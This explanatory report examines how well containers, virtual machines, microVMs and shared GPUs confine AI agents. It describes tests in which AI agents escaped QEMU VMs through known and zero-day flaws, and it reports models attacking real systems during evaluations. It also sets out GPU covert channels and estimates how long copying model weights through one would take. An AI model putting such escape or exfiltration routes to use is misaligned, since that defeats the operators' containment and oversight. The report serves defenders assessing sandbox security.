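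Edera did use a model in another test. It gave Claude Opus 4.6 root privileges inside one of its VMs, supplied documentation, answered the model's questions and told it to break out. The model tried for days without success. This test is more relevant to unknown flaws than the rerun was, but Edera ran it on its own product, and Mythos Preview had clearly surpassed Opus 4.6 on SandboxEscapeBench.

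Edera quotes Marchand and colleagues as saying that correctly configured and updated containers were still suitable for current models. The revised paper concludes more cautiously that developers should treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. The evidence for that advice is partly indirect. Agents have become much better at exploiting known flaws, and the previous section showed that new kernel flaws keep appearing, but the benchmark has not shown an agent escaping from a patched container.

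### Attacks on a network with no planted route

More recent evidence comes from a different kind of test, the cyber range, which is a simulated computer network where people or models can practise attacks. On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a company network that had passed a security design review and had no intentional route for an attacker, so the models had to find one themselves.

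OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

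AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The results therefore do not show how often the public version would succeed against a company with an active security team.

Zero Energy also does not test containers. A model succeeds by finding a path through a simulated company's computers, accounts and services. It can do this without exploiting a container runtime or a shared kernel, and without breaking out of its own sandbox into the host. A model that excelled at this might still fail to escape from a well-maintained container.

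The result addresses one of the gaps in SandboxEscapeBench, since nobody had planted the route that the models found. In April, Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier AISI range, which simulated a small and weakly defended network, according to AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Eight months later, two models could break into a much better defended network. Operators should not assume that agents can exploit only documented mistakes.

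Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, found some evidence that those abilities still have a limit. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100% on individual challenges in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the company saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with the Zero Energy result, although the two organisations may mean different things by a hardened target. The setup error and the lack of defenders could also explain part of the difference.

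### Ability and inclination

All these tests measure what a model can do when someone asks it to attack. An operator also needs to know how likely the model is to attempt an escape when nobody has asked, because the chance of an escape in any one run is roughly the chance that the agent tries multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds.

Suppose an agent tries to escape in one run out of 10,000 and half of its attempts succeed. An operator who runs it a million times should expect about 50 escapes. Halving either rate would halve the expected total, so strengthening the container and training the model not to attempt escape can both help. The two rates may be linked, however. OpenAI's agents probed most on their hardest tasks, and operators tend to give hard tasks more time and tokens, which could also help an attempt succeed.

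SandboxEscapeBench provides almost no evidence about whether agents are inclined to escape, because its prompt tells them to escape and permits it. Rashidi, who reviewed six papers on escapes and related attacks, describes RedCode, which comes somewhat closer to measuring inclination. Its more than 4,000 test cases check whether agents will run or write risky code. Agents refused dangerous actions on the operating system more readily than they refused code with subtle faults. But RedCode still measures how agents respond to requests, and an agent that refuses a harmful instruction might still take a harmful shortcut to finish a legitimate task.

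To measure directly how inclined an agent is to escape, researchers would have to give it ordinary work in a sandbox with a possible way out and see whether it leaves. They would need a very large number of runs to detect rare escapes, and the agent might behave differently if it recognised the test.

An agent can also cross a boundary unintentionally. InfoQ (2026) reported incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during security evaluations. The models had been told they were in an offline simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the internet reachable. They treated every address they could reach as part of the exercise and used only basic techniques. They did not try to copy themselves out of the test environment.

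## Do virtual machines and microVMs hold better?

A kernel flaw such as Dirty Pipe can let an agent out of a container. Inside a virtual machine (VM), the same flaw gives the agent control of only the VM's kernel, and it still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the host. Cloud providers have long relied on the hypervisor to keep their customers apart. In 2026 an AI agent got past the hypervisor on one researcher's computer, and researchers working with an AI model later found a way out of a stripped-down microVM.

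### How a virtual machine isolates code

The guest is the system inside a VM. On a Linux host, the hypervisor usually has two parts. One is KVM, a component of the host's kernel that controls the processor's virtualisation features. The other is an ordinary program, such as QEMU or Firecracker, that simulates the guest's disks, network cards and other devices.

The processor runs guest code in a separate mode, where the guest's kernel has its usual control over the programs inside the VM but none over the physical machine. When guest code tries something that would affect the physical machine, the processor pauses the guest and passes control to KVM. KVM handles the request itself or passes it to the device program, and then the guest resumes.

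The processor also translates every memory address in the guest twice. The guest's kernel controls the first translation, which keeps the guest's own programs apart. KVM controls the second, which determines where the data sits in the host's memory. As long as KVM maintains the second translation correctly, even an agent with full control of the guest's kernel can't access host memory outside the areas KVM has assigned to the guest.

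Devices connect the guest to the outside. When a program in the guest saves a file, the guest's kernel sends a request to a simulated disk. The device program reads the request and makes system calls to the host's kernel to store the data. The guest never makes system calls to the host directly.

### Where the remaining risk lies

An attacker who controls the guest can send malformed requests to every simulated device. A mistake in the code that interprets them may let the attacker overwrite the device program's memory and take the program over. Edera, which sells a competing hypervisor, argues in *"Isolation" isn't a security property. It's a spectrum* that this danger comes with all device simulation, not just QEMU's. QEMU is written in C, which does little to stop a program from writing outside the memory set aside for it. The gVisor project says that device programs also often run without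 a sandbox, so an attacker who takes one over may have free access to the host.

A flaw in KVM can be worse, because KVM is part of the host's kernel. KVM has to keep every guest's memory records up to date while the guests run. For speed, the host's kernel also simulates some devices itself, so an error in that code gives an attacker a direct route into the kernel.

Network traffic creates another route. A packet leaving the guest passes through a simulated network card and then the host kernel's ordinary networking code. That code also handles non-VM traffic, so replacing the device program does not remove it.

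The guest and host also share a processor. gVisor's developers cite L1 Terminal Fault, a processor flaw that can expose one VM's data to another VM on the same core. Giving a VM direct access to a GPU adds hardware and driver code to the attack surface.

### QEMU, Firecracker, Kata Containers and gVisor

QEMU can emulate many kinds of computer, including old ones, and it offers displays, sound, shared folders and several kinds of network connection. These features are convenient for developers, but each one adds code that a guest might attack.

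Amazon built Firecracker for a narrower purpose, to support its Lambda service, which runs short pieces of customers' code. According to Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020), Lambda originally used traditional VMs. Customers wanted it to start and scale faster, so Amazon wrote Firecracker as a new device program and released it in November 2018. In *Firecracker* (2020), Agache, Brooker and colleagues write that cloud providers had until then had to choose between VMs with strong security and high overhead and containers with weaker security and little overhead. By 2020 Firecracker was handling trillions of requests a month for Amazon.

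Firecracker gets most of its security by leaving out features. At launch, it gave a guest only a network card, a disk, a text console, a clock and timer, and a keyboard controller that could only restart the VM. Its developers wrote it in Rust, a language that prevents most of the memory errors common in C. A companion program, the jailer, confines the Firecracker process on the host, so an attacker who takes over that process faces another barrier.

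The paper counts about 50,000 lines of code in Firecracker and more than 1.4 million in QEMU. Both also use KVM, which adds about 120,000 lines by the paper's count. Firecracker therefore removes most of the device code, but KVM, the part of the boundary inside the host's kernel, is larger than Firecracker itself.

Firecracker also starts quickly and uses little memory. Cloud Native Now's *Containers Became the Unit of Speed* cites the project's report that a microVM can start in less than 125 milliseconds. Lin (2026), in *Paper Notes*, gives the memory overhead as about 3 MB per microVM, whereas Amazon's engineers measured roughly 130 MB for QEMU. With overhead this low, an operator can give every agent, or even every task, a fresh VM.

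Kata Containers is an open-source project that runs containers inside VMs while letting operators manage them with ordinary container tools. It can work with several hypervisors, including QEMU and Firecracker, so knowing that a system uses Kata isn't enough to judge how strong the boundary is. According to Edera, Kata uses QEMU by default, so an operator who installs it to get a minimal VM may get a feature-rich one instead.

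gVisor does not simulate a computer. Its substitute kernel is called the Sentry, and a separate process, the Gofer, manages access to files. The Sentry's developers wrote it in Go, another language that prevents many memory errors, and they test it continuously with malformed input. By default it may not create network connections on the host, and operators can also bar it from opening files there, which leaves all file access to the Gofer. *Gvisor inside* (2018) found that the host let it make 55 kinds of system call, out of the more than 300 that Linux offers. That number has probably changed since.

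The Sentry leaves many tasks to the host, such as keeping recently used files in memory. This avoids storing the same data twice, but gVisor's developers acknowledge that it slows some programs.

| System | Kernel the agent's code uses | Main host code it can reach | Published figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| QEMU with KVM | Full guest kernel | KVM and many possible devices | Over 1.4 million lines; roughly 130 MB overhead |
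| Firecracker with KVM | Full guest kernel | KVM and a few devices | About 50,000 lines; about 3 MB overhead; starts in under 125 ms |
| Kata Containers | Full guest kernel, with a container inside | Depends on the hypervisor, QEMU by default | Depends on the hypervisor |
| gVisor | Substitute kernel | Restricted host system calls, file process, network link | 55 host system calls in 2018 |

The number of lines of code or system calls is only a rough guide to safety, because a single flaw in a small interface is enough for an escape. The table may therefore exaggerate how much safer Firecracker and gVisor are than QEMU.

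### The Trail of Bits test

The security company Trail of Bits tested an ordinary VM against an AI agent in August 2026. OpenAI had given the company early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for security work. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* describes how its researcher Artem Dinaburg set the model to work on the kind of VM he normally uses as a sandbox. The VM ran under QEMU and KVM on his own Linux computer.

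Dinaburg told the agent that it was in a hacking competition and had to break out of the VM and read a secret file. The agent could do anything inside the VM but had to keep a log of its findings. Dinaburg gave it little guidance, and his main job was to restart the host by hand when it froze. The agent worked for about 12 hours at a stretch. It read source code and research papers, wrote small programs to test its ideas, and abandoned approaches that failed.

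In the first round, the host froze after about an hour. The agent had found that the host's kernel contained Januscape (CVE-2026-53359), a flaw made public a few weeks earlier. Nobody had published a working exploit, so the agent tried to write one, and its attempt crashed the host. Dinaburg counted this as an escape because he was confident the agent would have succeeded after revising the exploit. He then installed the newest kernel available for his Linux distribution, Debian 12.

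The second attempt went through libslirp, a library that provides networking for VMs. Debian 12 still had a version with a publicly recorded flaw. The agent also noticed that the library's developers had fixed another bug without labelling it a security problem. It combined the two to read and change memory on the host, and escaped. Dinaburg had not known that his VM used the library.

For the last round, he built QEMU and libslirp from their developers' latest code and left out the QEMU features he did not need. The agent first tried to reach the secret file through a printing service on the host, but the host's AppArmor rules blocked it. It then tried to read the host's memory through processor flaws, but this was too unreliable. Finally, it searched the source code of the host's kernel, QEMU and related libraries for new bugs. It escaped again by combining three zero-days with a fourth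 flaw that the kernel's developers had fixed but Debian had not.

In each round, Dinaburg's update removed the weaknesses the agent had just used, and the agent found others. In the first two rounds, the agent exploited the patch gap, the delay between a fix becoming public and reaching the machine. The last round shows that the agent could also find flaws that nobody had reported.

Dinaburg then ran the agent against Firecracker. The agent froze the host again, using kernel flaws that already had fixes, but it did not escape. He thought it might have succeeded with more time, though he still judged Firecracker a considerably harder target.

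### What the set-up leaves uncertain

The agent completed only two escapes, in the second and third rounds, but the post says it escaped three times, and others have repeated that number. A crash stops every sandbox on the host, but it doesn't give the agent control of anything.

All the evidence comes from one researcher's computer. Dinaburg did not repeat each round to measure a success rate, and the post gives no cost. GPT-5.6-Cyber is a specialised model and was instructed to escape. Like SandboxEscapeBench, the test therefore measures ability under favourable conditions and is weak evidence of what an agent would do during ordinary work.

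The agent also started outside the VM and connected to it over the network. Dinaburg set it up this way because he expected the VM to crash and did not want to lose the agent with it. He noted that this setup could let the agent cheat, but said he could check any final exploit. Even without cheating, the agent may have learned things about the host that it could not easily have seen from inside the VM. It also kept running through crashes that would have ended a confined agent's attempt, unless someone restarted the confined agent with its notes intact.

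Dinaburg had switched off the host's protections against known processor flaws, which made it less secure than a typical cloud server. This probably affected the result less than it might seem, because the agent gave up on those flaws and did not use them in its final escape.

The host was not fully up to date even in the last round. QEMU and libslirp were current, but the kernel still came from Debian 12 and lacked one of the relevant fixes. A current kernel would have broken the exploit chain the agent used. The agent might then have found a substitute, but the test can't show whether it would have.

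### Published flaws in Firecracker and gVisor

Firecracker and gVisor have both had security flaws. Amazon fixed a 2019 flaw in Firecracker, CVE-2019-18960, that allowed a guest to overflow a buffer in the device that carries messages between guest and host.

Amazon announced two more vulnerabilities in 2026. The first, in the jailer, let a user overwrite files on the host under certain conditions, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026). The attack required access to a folder on the host, which an agent inside a microVM would not normally have. Operators who relied on the jailer as a second barrier still had reason to update to version 1.13.2 or 1.14.1, which fixed the flaw.

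The second flaw was closer to an escape. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes an error that let a guest with root privileges write outside the intended memory. The guest could crash the Firecracker process and might also have been able to run code on the host, though running code required further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel. Anthropic reported the flaw, and Amazon fixed it in versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1.

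The flaw was in a way of connecting devices that was off by default. Amazon warned that switching it back off could slow disks and networks. Firecracker is safer than QEMU largely because it has few features, but users want speed and convenience, and each feature added to provide them can enlarge the attack surface.

gVisor's public vulnerabilities include CVE-2018-16359, which let a program in the sandbox rename files on the host, and CVE-2023-7258, which let a program with sufficient privileges crash its own sandbox. gVisor's developers fixed both. The first was a real failure of the boundary, while the second harmed only the sandbox.

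These short lists are encouraging, but they are hard to compare with QEMU's much longer one because QEMU is older, has far more code and has attracted more attention from researchers. The short lists also omit flaws in KVM and the rest of the host's kernel, which a microVM depends on for its security.

### Later attacks on microVMs

Vercel soon ran a more public test of its Vercel Sandbox product, which runs each customer's code in a container inside a Firecracker microVM. The company treats only the microVM as a security boundary and assumes that an attacker already controls everything inside it. On 18 August 2026, Vercel (2026) opened a two-week competition that offered up to $50,000 for each reported escape, from a total of $1 million. Before the competition, Vercel's chief technology officer had used an openly available model without safeguards to attack the product. The model studied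 the guest's kernel, built a VM to test its ideas and wrote a tool to search for bugs, but it did not escape.

A researcher in the competition, Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai, did better by discovering PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999), an error in how the host kernel's networking code checks packets from a guest. According to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026), a guest could use malicious packets to read the host's memory, crash the host or run code on it. Yibelo demonstrated the memory leak on Vercel's live service. Each packet revealed only about 32 bytes, but a guest could keep sending more packets.

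Yibelo produced the crash and the full escape only on his own machines, which he had set up to resemble Vercel's. Vercel said that no report in the competition showed anyone reading a customer's files or secrets, and nobody has reported a real attack that used the flaw. Firecracker was not escaped in the August test, but on 8 November OpenNET's *Выход из виртуального окружения Firecracker* (2026) reported a published demonstration in which the same flaw let code leave a Firecracker VM and run as root on the host.

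PwnEscape worked because a guest's packets eventually reach the host's kernel, however small the device program is. It was not a bug in Firecracker, and pwn.ai found no mistakes in how Vercel had set up its sandbox. A Red Hat developer wrote a kernel fix that adds a check before the kernel acts on certain packet data. He described it as an additional layer of defence and left a fuller check for later.

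Yibelo said that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was the main "reasoning engine" for the research, while people directed the investigation, questioned its findings and tested the promising ones. Because of that human involvement, PwnEscape is weaker evidence about autonomous agents than the Trail of Bits test. The researchers could also crash their own copies of the system without consequences, whereas an agent confined to a live service would risk ending its attempt or alerting the operator if it caused a crash. But once researchers have published a flaw, an agent on an unpatched host no longer has to discover it.

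Another flaw, in KVM, became public in November. Researchers used it to read 127 GB of memory from a host at the cloud company DigitalOcean, according to The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026). It affected machines with AMD processors and nested virtualisation, a feature that lets a guest run its own VMs. The flaw leaked memory rather than letting a guest escape, but that much memory could contain passwords or other customers' data. Most agents don't need nested virtualisation, so operators can usually leave it off to expose less of KVM.

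A microVM also doesn't protect against mistakes in the network rules around it. In October the security company AIR reported a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filter. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) explains that an agent could exploit the way servers handle digital certificates to send data to destinations the operator had not approved, without breaking out of the microVM.

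### Do all virtual machines fail, or only ordinary ones?

Trail of Bits concluded that operators can no longer assume that "a mere VM" will contain a sufficiently advanced agent. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) drew the same lesson in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, where he introduced the test by saying "It won't work." On this reading, agents have become good enough at finding flaws that a VM only delays them. The last round of the test supports this reading, because the agent escaped even after Dinaburg had removed unneeded features and installed the latest QEMU.

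Others blame the particular VM that was tested. The headline of InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) calls for better maintenance of VMs and operating systems. The test gives this view some support, since known flaws accounted for the first two rounds and contributed to the third, and both completed escapes depended on networking software that Firecracker does not use. According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, Paolo Bonzini, a QEMU maintainer, said that a feature behind one of the new flaws was needed only for very old versions of Windows and should be retired. Trail of Bits itself recommended Firecracker as a starting point, which suggests that it considers some VMs safer than others.

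The August test fits the second reading better. A strong agent escaped within a day from an ordinary VM with many features and late updates, but the same agent did not escape from Firecracker, a minimal one. One failed attempt is not strong evidence that microVMs are safe, though, and discoveries in the following months weakened it further. PwnEscape reached the host from a well-configured microVM, and the DigitalOcean leak came from KVM, which Firecracker also needs.

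These later flaws suggest that the host's kernel is now the main weakness of a minimal VM. Edera had made this argument about the August test, pointing out that Firecracker reduces the device code but still relies on KVM inside a large, shared kernel. Edera's product uses a smaller hypervisor outside the Linux kernel and simulates no devices by default. The argument is sound, although Edera profits from it. Trail of Bits audited the product and, according to Edera, found no serious problems, but an audit is a different test from days of attack by an agent.

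VMs still confine programs better than containers do, because a microVM exposes much less host code to attack. To escape, a program has to find a flaw in the host code that handles its memory, devices and packets. OpenAI and other developers have moved agents into microVMs.

The advantage depends on how quickly operators update the host, because a microVM on an old kernel may be no safer than a current container. Trail of Bits now considers a rapidly updated distribution a requirement. It also recommends limiting how long an agent can run and giving it a fresh environment each time. In its test, the agent needed about an hour to reach the first crash and much longer to build its final escape. Deleting the sandbox after 20 minutes would interrupt that work, unless the agent could save its notes and continue in the next sandbox.

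## What can one user of a shared GPU learn about another?

Two agents in separate virtual machines may still use the same GPU. Data-centre GPUs are expensive, and one workload often leaves much of a GPU idle, so cloud providers let several tenants share it. Researchers have shown that one tenant can learn about another through a shared GPU, and that cooperating programs can use it as a covert channel.

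### How tenants share a GPU

A GPU has many small processing units (132 in NVIDIA's H100) and memory separate from the computer's main memory. The processing units share a large cache, which holds recently used data for faster access. Programs refer to their data by virtual addresses, and the GPU has to look up the matching physical addresses. These lookups are slow, so the GPU keeps recent results in a translation cache, called a translation lookaside buffer.

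The simplest arrangement gives each tenant a whole GPU. Tenants then share nothing on the chip, but GPUs in the same server may still share the links that connect them to each other and to the main processor.

By default, NVIDIA GPUs use time-slicing, in which a scheduler gives one program the whole GPU for a few milliseconds and then switches to the next. Vendors describe the resulting protection differently. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* says there is no memory or fault isolation between the programs, and AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* also says memory is not isolated. Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE* says software does isolate the programs' address spaces and errors. The statements about memory may refer to different things. Each program has its own address table, so it can't normally read another program's data, but it has no reserved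 share of the memory. This doesn't resolve the disagreement about faults.

NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs run on a GPU at the same time. An operator can limit how much of the processing units and memory each program uses, but these limits exist only in software. *Veiled Pathways* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues) notes that the programs still share the scheduling hardware, caches and memory bandwidth. *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023) warns against using MPS between users who do not trust each other, because it does not separate address spaces or stop an error in one program from affecting the others.

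Virtual GPUs (vGPUs) are meant for virtual machines (VMs). A manager program in the hypervisor divides the GPU's memory into fixed shares. On NVIDIA GPUs, each share stays reserved for one vGPU until the operator deletes that vGPU. Usually, the VMs take turns on the processing units, as in time-slicing.

Of the ways to share a GPU, Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) separates users the most. NVIDIA introduced it in 2020 with the A100, a data-centre GPU. It splits the chip into as many as seven partitions, each with its own processing units, its own part of the cache and its own path to memory. Programs in different partitions can run at the same time.

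| Mode | Compute | Cache | Memory | Address translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole GPU per tenant | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| Time-slicing | Programs take turns | Shared | Separate addresses, no reserved share | Separate tables, shared translation cache |
| MPS | Software limits | Shared | Software limits | Shared |
| Time-sliced virtual GPU | VMs take turns | Shared | Fixed share for each VM | Separate tables, shared translation cache |
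| MIG | Separate | Separate | Separate | Last-level translation cache shared on A30 and A100; NVIDIA says it has closed this side channel on newer models |

Operators can also combine these modes on some recent GPUs by having several VMs take turns within one MIG partition. NVIDIA suggests this for providers that need firm boundaries between groups of tenants, but tenants in the same group have only the weaker protection of time-sharing. Microsoft recommends MIG for production work on its cloud and time-slicing for experiments.

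### Data left behind in memory

Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes the most serious leak of this kind, a flaw (CVE-2023-4969) that let one program read data another had left in a GPU's local memory, a small, fast store beside the processing units. According to CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, this memory ranges from tens of kilobytes to several megabytes. The affected GPUs did not clear it between programs, so a program could receive someone else's data without any subtle measurement, just by reading the memory before writing to it.

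Trail of Bits tested 11 devices from seven vendors and found the flaw in products from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm. Google confirmed that some Imagination GPUs also had it. NVIDIA and Arm said their products were unaffected, and the researchers did not see the flaw on the Intel hardware they tested. Earlier researchers had found similar leaks on NVIDIA GPUs, which may be why the company had already dealt with the problem.

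The researchers demonstrated the leak on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, where one program captured data from another that was running a language model with seven billion parameters. Each operation on the GPU could expose about 5.5 MB. The model had roughly 33 layers, so a single query could leak about 181 MB. This was only part of the model's data, but it was enough to identify which public model the victim was using. The researchers combined that model's published weights (the numbers it learned in training) with a small piece of the captured data to reconstruct the answer the victim was reading. Some words were missing, repeated or wrong, but the meaning was clear.

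The attack was easier in this demonstration because the victim used a public model in an interactive chat and the researchers had replaced one of the software's mathematical routines with their own version. But the spying program needed no special privileges, only permission to run code on the GPU. It could also work from a different container, because a container's restrictions don't clear the GPU's memory.

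Imagination released a fix in December 2023, and Qualcomm updated the firmware for some devices. Apple confirmed fixes for its A17 and M3 processors, but a MacBook Air with the older M2 still appeared vulnerable when Trail of Bits retested it on 10 January 2024.

AMD began releasing its fix in May 2024. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a new operating mode that stops programs from running on the GPU at the same time and clears registers, the small memories inside the processing units, when switching between programs. The mode reduces performance, especially when many programs would otherwise run together. It is off by default, so an operator who has installed every update may still be exposed. The update for some consumer graphics cards was not due until October 2025, 21 months after the disclosure.

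Software developers can protect themselves by clearing local memory at the end of each GPU routine, but Trail of Bits warned that many would find this difficult. The tools that translate source code for the GPU may remove the clearing step as unnecessary, and developers have few ways to check whether it is still there.

A similar flaw followed LeftoverLocals. AMD's *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE*, first published in February 2025, reports that the company's Linux drivers also failed to properly clear the GPU's main memory (CVE-2024-36353). Linux kernels have included the fix since version 6.10, and AMD does not believe the flaw affects products that use ROCm, its software for GPU computing. In *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, AMD offers the same optional mode as protection against a leak through registers.

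### Signals from taking turns

A vendor can fix a leftover-memory flaw by erasing the data. Side channels are harder to remove because the observer measures how the victim's activity affects something they share, without ever reading the victim's data. It then compares the resulting pattern with patterns recorded in advance.

Under time-slicing, programs share a GPU by taking turns. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) showed that a program can estimate how long its neighbour's turns last. Each turn has a maximum length, but the actual length depends on how much work the neighbour has ready. Over time, the turns form a pattern that differs between kinds of work.

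The researchers tested three NVIDIA consumer cards, the RTX 2080 Ti, 3080 and 4090. They identified which of 20 image-recognition models a victim was training with an average F1 score of 94.40% (F1 combines false matches and missed ones, and a perfect score is 100%). They also identified which of 200 websites a victim had opened in Chrome, with an average accuracy of 92.84%. Accuracy was slightly higher with MPS switched on than off, so MPS did not help the victim.

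Other activity on the GPU made the attack much less reliable. With one to three extra programs running on the RTX 4090, the average score for identifying models fell to 73.74%. The score stayed fairly high when the amount of background activity matched what the researchers had recorded beforehand, but in the worst mismatch it dropped to 50.16%, about ten times what random guessing among 20 models would achieve.

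NVIDIA replied that such leaks are hard to eliminate without greatly reducing performance. It advised users to isolate very sensitive work with MIG or confidential computing. Kim and colleagues suggest giving every program turns of equal length, so that their duration reveals nothing. This wastes time whenever a program has too little work to fill its turn.

### Signals between virtual machines

A virtual GPU gives each VM a fixed share of memory, but the VMs take turns using the same translation cache. When one VM's turn ends, the cache still holds traces of the addresses it used. *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (Jin, Guo and Zhang, NDSS security conference, February 2026) demonstrates an attack that uses those traces. An observing VM fills the cache with its own entries and later checks which ones the victim has displaced.

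The researchers used an NVIDIA A10, a common choice for cloud desktops. The victim opened websites in the Edge browser on a virtual Windows desktop while an attacker monitored the cache from another VM. The attacker identified each site from a set of 100 with an average accuracy of 91%. The attacker recognised 44 sites on every attempt, but two others on only 45% of attempts. Many errors involved related sites, such as outlook.com and live.com, which belong to the same company.

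In another test, a player of the video game Counter-Strike 2 used the same signal to detect an opponent hiding behind an obstacle. The researchers chose six possible hiding places on each of four maps, and the signal pointed to the correct one every time. These examples differ greatly from what most AI agents do, but they show that the leak crossed the boundary between the VMs. The attacker needed no software flaw and controlled only its own VM.

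NVIDIA decided the behaviour was "not a bug", though it said newer GPUs would isolate the translation cache better. The company could remove the leak on existing GPUs by emptying the cache after every turn. Jin and colleagues doubt this is practical, because each VM would have to repeat its slow address lookups at the start of its next turn.

### Signals between MIG partitions

MIG should prevent both of these attacks, since its partitions neither take turns nor share a data cache. But Zhang and colleagues found that on the A30 and A100, the first generation of GPUs with MIG, the partitions shared the last level of the translation cache, although NVIDIA had said that MIG divided the entire memory system.

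The researchers used the shared last level of the translation cache as a covert channel between two partitions. In the laboratory, it carried about 31 kilobits a second with an error rate of 0.21%. It worked nearly as well on an A100 rented from a commercial cloud provider. It still carried more than 25 kilobits a second while the sender's partition was training a neural network. The channel has little noise because the other levels of the cache are so large that ordinary programs rarely need the last one.

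The same cache also worked as a side channel. Zhang and colleagues observed the first 30 seconds of a training run in another partition and identified with 100% accuracy which of six machine-learning frameworks it used. They reported the flaw to NVIDIA in October 2022 and had received no update when they published a year later. NVIDIA has since said that its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, closes this side channel.

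MIG partitions also share the PCIe bus, which connects the GPU to the main processor and its memory. In 2024, Miao and colleagues sent data between partitions at over 6 kilobits a second by creating congestion on the bus. They also identified which of 12 language models a victim was running, with 93.75% accuracy. Identifying the model depended on the victim moving its weights between main memory and the GPU during use, which operators do when a model is too large for GPU memory. A model that fits entirely in GPU memory creates little traffic to observe.

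In *Behind Bars*, another USENIX Security 2026 paper, Gu, Levine and colleagues examined the H100. They first checked the data cache and found that MIG divides it as NVIDIA claims. A program in one partition cannot push another partition's data out of the cache, so the standard way of spying through a cache fails.

They did find another kind of interference, caused by memory barriers, which are instructions that force a program's memory operations to happen in the right order. On the H100, a barrier in one partition slightly slows certain memory reads in the others. Programs rarely issue barriers themselves, but the GPU issues them automatically whenever a program launches a new routine. Language models launch routines constantly. GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small model, launched about 19,000 while answering a single prompt. An observer in another partition can therefore detect the timing of the model's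 work.

The researchers used this rhythm to identify which of 20 language models the victim was running, with an F1 score of 94.28%. They could also estimate the length of an answer, because a model produces its output one token at a time. For GPT-Neo 1.3B and answers of 30 to 100 tokens, they found the exact number of tokens in 97.4% of cases. For some models, they could also tell the length of the prompt. The words themselves did not leak, but the two lengths together hint at the user's task. For example, a long prompt with a short answer suggests a summary.

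The length attack works well only if the model handles one prompt at a time. When it processes several together, an observer can see how long the answers are but can't reliably match them to prompts. Gu and colleagues argue that operators mostly use MIG for light workloads, where single prompts are common.

The H200 behaved like the H100. On the older A100 and A30, barriers also caused interference, but launching a routine did not trigger barriers, so the covert channel worked but the attacks on language models did not. NVIDIA says the newer generation closed the leak through the translation cache, but that generation has a leak that the older one largely lacks. Changing the driver version made no difference in the researchers' tests, which covered releases up to July 2025. The researchers informed NVIDIA in June 2025, and the company asked them to delay publication until October. They also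 told AMD, whose MI300X divides a GPU in a similar way, but they had no AMD hardware to test.

### Signals between separate GPUs

Tenants who each have their own GPU may still share the link between GPUs. In large servers, this link is NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) studied two ways it reveals traffic. Transfers slow down when the link is busy, and the GPU's performance counters, which are meant for developers, record how much data is passing.

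The tests used a server with P100 GPUs and a Google cloud machine with V100s. Two programs on different GPUs communicated over a covert channel at 70.59 kilobits a second, with an error rate of 4.78%. As a side channel, the link between the GPUs revealed which of 18 applications a victim was running, with an F1 score of up to 97.78%. It also revealed which of 50 cartoon characters a victim was drawing in Blender, a 3D graphics program, with an F1 score of 91.56%.

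The researchers then repeated the Blender test between two VMs, each with its own pair of GPUs, and scored 88.57%. This is limited evidence about public clouds because the researchers rented one Google machine and created both VMs inside it. They did not spy across a boundary that Google had set up between customers. The observer also had to install an older driver in its own VM to read the performance counters. Both GPU models are several generations old, and the team did not test newer versions of NVLink or NVSwitch, which connects larger groups of GPUs.

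### How much can such a channel carry?

A covert channel running at 70 kilobits a second carries 31.5 megabytes in an hour, or roughly five million words of plain English text. It carries a 256-bit encryption key in about four milliseconds.

This is somewhat optimistic, because about one bit in 21 arrived wrong on the NVLink channel. The sender has to add redundant data so that the receiver can correct the errors. Gu and colleagues use a standard formula for what remains:

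capacity = rate × (1 − H(e)), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

Here e is the share of bits that arrive wrong. When e is 4.78%, H(e) is about 0.28, so the rate falls from 70.59 to about 51 kilobits a second, or 23 megabytes an hour.

A large model's weights are far bigger. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. The table shows how long each channel would take to copy it at the published rates. Only the figure for memory barriers accounts for errors.

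| Channel | Kilobits a second | Data in one hour | Time to copy 140 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink between GPUs | 70 | 31.5 MB | About 6 months |
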